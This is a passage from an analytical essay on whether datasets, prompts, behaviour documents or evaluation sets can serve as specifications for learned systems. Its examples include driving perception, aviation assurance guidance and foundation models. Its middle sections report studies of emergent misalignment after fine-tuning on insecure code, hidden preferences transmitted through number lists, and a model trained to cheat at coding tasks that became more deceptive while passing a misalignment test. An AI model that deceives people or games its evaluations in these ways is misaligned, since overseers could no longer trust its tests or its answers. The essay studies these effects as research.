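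| Lane detector | Limits on position errors, false markings, missed markings and runs of frames without a detection |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 88.9%, recall above 91.0%, precision above 99.5%, and a mean squared position error below "0.66 m" |

Each link has a written justification. The 30 cm threshold for false markings, for example, is meant to exclude debris and fragments of worn paint. Shahbeigi and colleagues start with one limited set of conditions, such as sunny weather, and add one attribute at a time, such as rain, until the sets together cover the whole operational design domain. They also record which attributes they left out as irrelevant, such as air temperature.

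Because they publish the reasons, an outsider can check them. The accuracy limit comes from the 143 frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that failures tend to persist, with a growth factor of 1.05, and that the probability of failing throughout has to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They arrive at a failure rate of at most 2.7% per frame, which means an accuracy of at least 97.3%. These figures fit the formula

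p¹⁴³ · 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

in which each frame is 1.05 times as likely to fail as the one before. But if p starts at 2.7%, it passes 100% after 75 frames, which is impossible. Stopping it at 100% would change the permitted failure rate to about 24%.

Shahbeigi and colleagues relax the limit from 97.3% to 88.9%, which permits four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards in the system and the results of validation, but give no calculation. For recall and precision, they return to the 2.7%.

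The detector must also produce at least one detection in any 94 frames. The corresponding limit allows up to 79.8% of frames to have none, because at that rate the probability that 94 independent frames would all lack a detection is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the two time limits imply 100 frames a second, so the car moves only 31 cm between frames, and the frames are very unlikely to be independent. A model could also meet the mean squared error limit of 0.66 m² and still break the perception requirement in every frame. If it were always wrong by 0.8 m, its mean squared error would be 0.64 m².

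These weaknesses don't count against traceability, because an assessor can point to the step where 97.3% became 88.9% and ask for the missing calculation. Nobody could do that with SMIRK's 93%, which had no derivation. Someone still has to check the reasons, because a complete table of links can contain bad ones.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the requirements for the dataset to later work, and they don't report testing a trained model against the limits. They also write that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates earlier assumptions, so the team has to repeat the safety process. Since a detector makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same image, a team would need a rule for which failures count. Otherwise the team would have to repeat the process even for a model well within the 88.9% limit.

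### What aviation bodies have decided

Aviation has relied on tracing code to requirements at least as heavily as the car industry has, so its standards bodies faced the same break in traceability. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, have been working on a joint guideline for machine learning since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the guideline's seventh draft, acknowledges that the low-level design a machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

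The draft deals with this by defining a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers treat it as a single unit when they assess safety, so they can set requirements for the whole unit without tracing them to individual weights. The draft also sets objectives for the constituent's data and learning process, which become more demanding as the possible harm increases. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors.

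The drafting group also limits where engineers may use the guideline. They can't use it if the hazard analysis calls for anything stricter than Level C, the middle of aviation's five software grades. It also covers only supervised learning that ends before the aircraft enters service. The group says it set the limit because the technology is new. Restricting use in this way is more cautious than relying on any of the four kinds of link, because it keeps learned components out of the most critical functions instead of claiming that the new evidence is as good as the old.

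The group planned to publish the guideline in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European regulator, EASA, reached a similar view earlier. Aviation Today (2021) quotes its proposal to shift assurance to the data, the learning process and the verification of that process, which EASA calls "learning assurance". *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops such systems, extends the V model into a W. Engineers still start with requirements, but then manage the data, train the model and verify the learning. They then implement the model on the aircraft's hardware, verify it again and return to the system requirements. An additional step checks the data and the learning independently.

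In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. It asks for a clear link to the safety assessment and for controls on how developers select and label data. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and followed them in June 2026 with a third version of its guidance, which it extended to reinforcement learning and operations without a human present.

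Applicants still have to work out most of the links themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into learning assurance. Rabe counts 72 objectives in EASA's earlier publications, but an objective to have representative data doesn't specify how finely a team should divide the system's operating conditions.

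### Forgotten requirements and unwanted functions

Traces can still reveal a forgotten requirement. If the system has to recognise wheelchair users and the team has listed them in its domain coverage model, a lack of images will show up as an empty part of that model, and a lack of tests as a limit without a result. This works only for groups that somebody thought to list, just as no trace for the radar function could reveal a requirement that nobody had written.

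When a requirement changes, traces are still useful, but they save less work for a trained detector than for the radar function. Suppose a carmaker raises the top speed at which its emergency brake works from 70 to 90 km/h. At the new top speed, the car travels 100 m in four seconds instead of 78 m, and engineers can follow the traces to the distance ranges, labelling rules and tests they have to extend. In the radar function, they could then leave unrelated code alone. The detector has to be retrained, which can change its behaviour at any distance, so they have to repeat all the tests, including those for requirements that stayed the same.

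Engineers still have to give reasons, though mostly for their own decisions. An assessor can ask why the dataset contains a certain kind of image, why annotators measure from the edge nearest the road, or why version 3 replaced version 2, but not why a particular weight in the network has its value.

The four kinds of link can't replace the search for unwanted functions. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise upright shapes on pavements instead of people. Every training image traces to a part of the domain coverage model, and each version scored higher than the last. For a correct detection, the most influential images show people on pavements, which looks sensible. The test results meet their limits because the test images come from the same streets as the training images. An engineer would find an unwanted function in the radar software as a routine with no requirement attached to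 it, but the detector's unwanted rule is spread over the same weights as the wanted one, so no separate part lacks a link.

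## Whether the dataset can be called the specification of a pretrained foundation model

The dataset view assumes that a team chose its training data for one task and that the labels give the right answers. A reviewer can't tell what is missing from data that nobody chose for a task, or what the model is supposed to do if the labels don't give the right answers.

Many developers now start from a foundation model, which somebody pretrained on broad data so that others can adapt or prompt it for many tasks. Pretraining data usually meet neither condition. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, with the loss

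L = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually comes next. Every token is thus a label, but it only records what somebody wrote. If one web page says that a bridge opened in 1936 and another says 1937, the loss treats both years as correct.

The training data is also too large for an ordinary review. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open language model. A reviewer who spent one second on each document, day and night, would need about a century. Only about one token in 2,900 belongs to the last stage of training, in which developers teach the model how to respond to people.

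Pretraining data for vision models can come closer to a specification. COCO, for example, has boxes around people in everyday photos, but nobody chose the photos to represent what a car's camera sees. Aravantinos and Diehl limit their proposal to supervised learning, but they mention developers who remove the last layers of a trained network and adapt the rest to a new function. They conclude that the earlier training has no connection to the final task, so engineers can't trace it in the paper's sense.

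Someone who wants to keep the idea of a specification can respond in three ways:

- The dataset view still holds, but only for the adaptation data, the examples used to fine-tune the model for its task.
- The dataset view fails, and a written document or an evaluation set becomes the specification.
- Nothing takes over the role of the specification.

### A pretrained model inside a pedestrian detector

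Suppose a carmaker takes a pretrained vision model, adds a layer that outputs bounding boxes, and fine-tunes it on labelled images of pedestrians. The fine-tuning dataset still largely serves as a specification, because its labels define who counts as a pedestrian and an assessor can check its coverage.

The team would have to add the pretrained weights to Aravantinos and Diehl's learning configuration. But a reviewer can't read the weights, and they affect how the detector handles images unlike those in the fine-tuning set.

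*2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure* (2025) describes detectors for roadside cameras, trained on a limited set of real images. A detector that started from random weights did worse than versions pretrained on the photo collections COCO or Open Images, and it also failed to generalize to new lighting conditions. The real images alone therefore didn't determine how well a detector would work in different light.

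The same experiments suggest a way to defend the dataset view. The gap was smaller when the developers first trained on two million synthetic images. Such images meet both conditions, because a team can generate them for its own task and the simulator can label them. A carmaker could try to replace borrowed pretraining data with data it can specify. However, for deployment the developers chose a model that started from Open Images weights and was then trained on the synthetic images too.

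Pretraining may also fill gaps that the team knows about. If the dataset has too few people crouching or lying at night, a pretrained model might still recognise them because its pretraining data included similar postures. The team can't tell from its own dataset whether the model will do so, so it has to test this, and repeat the test whenever it switches pretrained models.

Developers deliberately rely on the knowledge that vision-language models, which take images and text as input, gain in pretraining. *VLM-CASE* (2026) explains that training on web-scale data gives these models broad knowledge that task-specific driving models lack, some of which helps in rare situations. If a carmaker uses such a model for knowledge missing from the carmaker's own data, that data can't be the model's whole specification.

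What the model adds may be wrong. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that driving models built on vision-language models may fail to detect pedestrians or may perceive objects that don't exist, which can cause ghost braking. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on driving data by comparing answers with and without the image, changing the weather in the scene, rewording the questions, and asking about spatial relations. The models' accuracy looked competitive, but they relied heavily on patterns in language, reacted little to changes in the scene, and made confident decisions even without an image.

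A model like this may report that a crossing is clear because that is the usual answer, whatever the camera shows. The results may not apply to a model that a carmaker has fine-tuned for its own cameras, but the carmaker can easily check. The carmaker could also write a partial specification requiring that the model never report a clear road when it has received no image.

Most proposals for making such models safe go beyond the fine-tuning data. *VLM-CASE* reviews designs in which the model plans, sets parameters such as the desired speed, shapes the rewards for training another system, or drives the car itself. None of these designs has a safety guarantee built into its structure. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) calls for better benchmarks and monitors that detect false perceptions while the car is driving. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*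 (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counts data curation, evaluation and assurance among the engineering challenges.

A dataset requirements specification is still worth writing for a fine-tuned pedestrian detector. It governs the part of the training that the carmaker controls, and because the detector can output only boxes, pretraining can cause few kinds of unexpected behavior. A general-purpose language model can answer almost any question, so it is harder to treat its adaptation data as a specification.

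### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance.

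None of the 6,000 examples required such answers. A reviewer would have found bad code in them, but nothing about, say, what the model would do as ruler of the world. This is strong evidence against treating the adaptation data as a specification of everything the model does.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the requests presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The requests are part of the data, so defenders of the dataset view can say that a difference in the data explained the difference in behaviour. But to predict the change in behaviour, a reviewer would have had to know that a sentence about a security course affects how the model answers questions about power.

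The control doesn't always work, either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used the same two datasets on a smaller, 14-billion-weight model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

Schreiber and Goldstein kept the data the same and changed the pretrained model. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with one seed, and the rest with neither. In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. The largest model ended the friendship after training on secure code, and threatened the person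 with a gun after training on insecure code.

Several experiments suggest that models learn the bad character in pretraining and that fine-tuning brings it out. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o for internal features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. When the researchers artificially strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, that model gave misaligned answers too.

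Nadaf found a comparable pattern in the 14-billion-weight model before any narrow fine-tuning. Suppressing it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal state before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. They concluded that the fine-tuning data also matter. Even the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow caused some broad misalignment in their experiments, though less than the most downvoted ones.

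The first of two practical replies is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, they found a copy that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. The number of steps belongs to the learning configuration, so this result fits Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal. But Schreiber and Goldstein needed a separate test of misalignment to find out when to stop.

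The other reply is to add good data. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, and its misalignment score dropped to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5%. This is good news for developers, but it gives the dataset view only limited support, because no one could tell from the health advice alone that it would repair the effects of insecure code.

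### A preference passed on through numbers

Reviewers could see that the code in Betley's experiment was insecure, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a case in which reviewers would see nothing wrong with the data. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes said cats.

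Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per dataset. They kept only examples that consisted entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. No written requirement on the content of the data could have excluded the preference; that would have required a rule about which model may produce the numbers.

They argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

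W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank, and α scales the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

One of their student models learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. At rank 32, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers left out the training system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's question.

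A developer can therefore probably avoid the problem, at least in small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so the explanation may not cover those models.

Nief and colleagues' results make the preference less alarming but give little support to the view that the dataset is the specification. If the same kind of data produces a strong preference at one rank and none at another, a reviewer can't tell from the data what the model will do. The experiments don't show that anything similar happens in detectors, but a team that uses a pretrained model to label its images should still record which model it used.

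### Prompts, preferences and behaviour documents

If the adaptation data don't specify a language model's behaviour, its developers' written instructions might. The invented examples below show which kinds of instruction count as partial specifications, meaning constraints that apply to every input.

| Instruction | Partial specification? |
|---|---|
| Prompt: "If the trip crosses a border, mention visa rules." | Yes, if a checker can recognise such trips and such mentions |
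| Preference data: "For this question, answer A is better than answer B." | No, it covers one question and sets no minimum standard |
| Behaviour document: "Never reveal a user's password." | Yes |
| Behaviour document: "Be helpful without being pushy." | Not until somebody defines "pushy" |

Developers use preference data to train a model towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. A common method gives each answer a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is

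P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable. If both answers are dangerous, the data only record which is less dangerous. Preference data are therefore more like a dataset with weak labels than like a partial specification.

Prompts fit the definition better than the dataset does. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares how developers specify different kinds of software. It lists the training data, architecture and training pipeline for traditional machine learning, much as Aravantinos and Diehl do, and prompts for language models. Kästner, a co-author, elsewhere treats a trained model as a requirement learned from data.

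In one study, researchers wrote 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt contained ten of the 20, so they could compare how often models met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. Leaving a requirement out lowered that rate by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models guessed requirements about format well (70.7%), but were bad at guessing requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather (22.9%).

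A partial specification may leave things open, so the gaps alone don't disqualify a prompt. But developers come to depend on what the model happens to do in the gaps. When Yang and colleagues switched to another version of a model, compliance with 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text from the same prompt.

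Stating every requirement in the prompt reduced how well models followed each one by up to 19%. Using test results to choose and word the requirements worked better, improving performance by 4.8% on average. Newer models probably follow long prompts more reliably than the ones in this experiment. After each update, developers will still have to retest the requirements they left out of the prompt, which they can only do if they have written them down somewhere.

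Behaviour documents apply to all of a model's uses. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in OpenAI's Model Spec. They drew pairs of values at random from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the board saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

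Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and found substantial disagreement between the models in over 70,000 cases. They then had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five failed on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly with one another.

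Zhang and colleagues take the cases in which all five models fail as a sign that the document is at fault, and they found principles in it that contradict each other. A contradiction is worse than a gap because a partial specification has to permit at least one output for every input. If one rule required the model to write whatever the user asks and another forbade unsupported claims, no answer to the request about the cloud would satisfy both. A developer can repair this by ranking the rules, so the finding is a reason to revise the document and doesn't show that a document can't serve as a partial specification. The five models may also have failed together because OpenAI trained them in similar ways.

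Ambiguity is harder to repair. Any two of the three judges agreed on only about 70% of answers. Among the requests on which the models disagreed most, all five models failed on 9.7% when the verdict went by majority, but on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. In other cases, very different answers all passed. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. But an assessor needs to know whether an answer satisfies a rule, and for many of these answers that depended on who was judging.

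### The evaluation set as the specification

Developers can avoid arguments about wording by agreeing on a set of test questions and a way to score the answers. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents such a test with 5,043 questions, some about users with malicious intentions. A carmaker could require every supplier's model to reach a certain score on it. Unlike a dataset requirements specification, this requirement works whatever data the supplier trained its model on.

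Like any finite dataset, it covers only the examples it contains. If a model answered all 5,043 questions correctly, the formula for tests without failures would put its error rate below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. That bound would hold only for questions drawn at random from the same source, and passengers and traffic won't follow that distribution.

The choice of questions can also decide the result, as the two question sets in Betley's experiment showed. Wang and colleagues describe a model trained to cheat on coding tasks that scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive. In another experiment, when 5% of the training data was bad, the misalignment score was still zero, but the feature linked to immoral characters was already more active. A developer who treated the main test as the specification would have approved both models.

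Evaluation sets are still the only candidate that lets people test the finished model. Early stopping, better prompts and the discovery of misalignment all depended on such tests. Teams also test a pedestrian detector against a performance target, but they can describe its operational design domain and sample from it. Nobody has a comparable description of everything people may ask a general-purpose assistant.

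### Matching answers to the pretraining text

The remaining candidate is the pretraining data themselves. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to show where a language model's words also occur in its training text. It works in four main steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the passages made up of the rarest words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, this means 23 passages.
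3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

On average this took 4.46 seconds, although the tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens. Influence functions would take far too much computation at that scale.

OLMoTrace is fast because it doesn't try to identify what caused an answer. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't read a match as the reason for an answer or as evidence that it is true. The model may have learned a fact from other pages that word it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that changes in wording easily defeat the method. When the researchers renamed the variables in a piece of code, OLMoTrace could no longer match long passages, and the true source often dropped from the top of the list.

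Even a perfect match wouldn't justify an answer the way a requirement justifies a line of code. For the radar function, an engineer can point to the four-second rule and explain why somebody wanted it. A web page with the wrong year for a bridge is in the corpus only because somebody collected it along with billions of others. This supports the view that nothing in the pretraining data serves as a specification.

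The tool is still useful for checking facts, because a user can open the matching page and judge its source. Some matches also lead to data that developers chose for a purpose. In one case, the model solved a competition math problem, and a step of its calculation appeared word for word in the data for the last stage of training. A reviewer could ask why that training example was included and whether it was right. But the tool needs the complete training data, which many developers keep secret, so a carmaker that buys a model from one of them can't make even this limited check.
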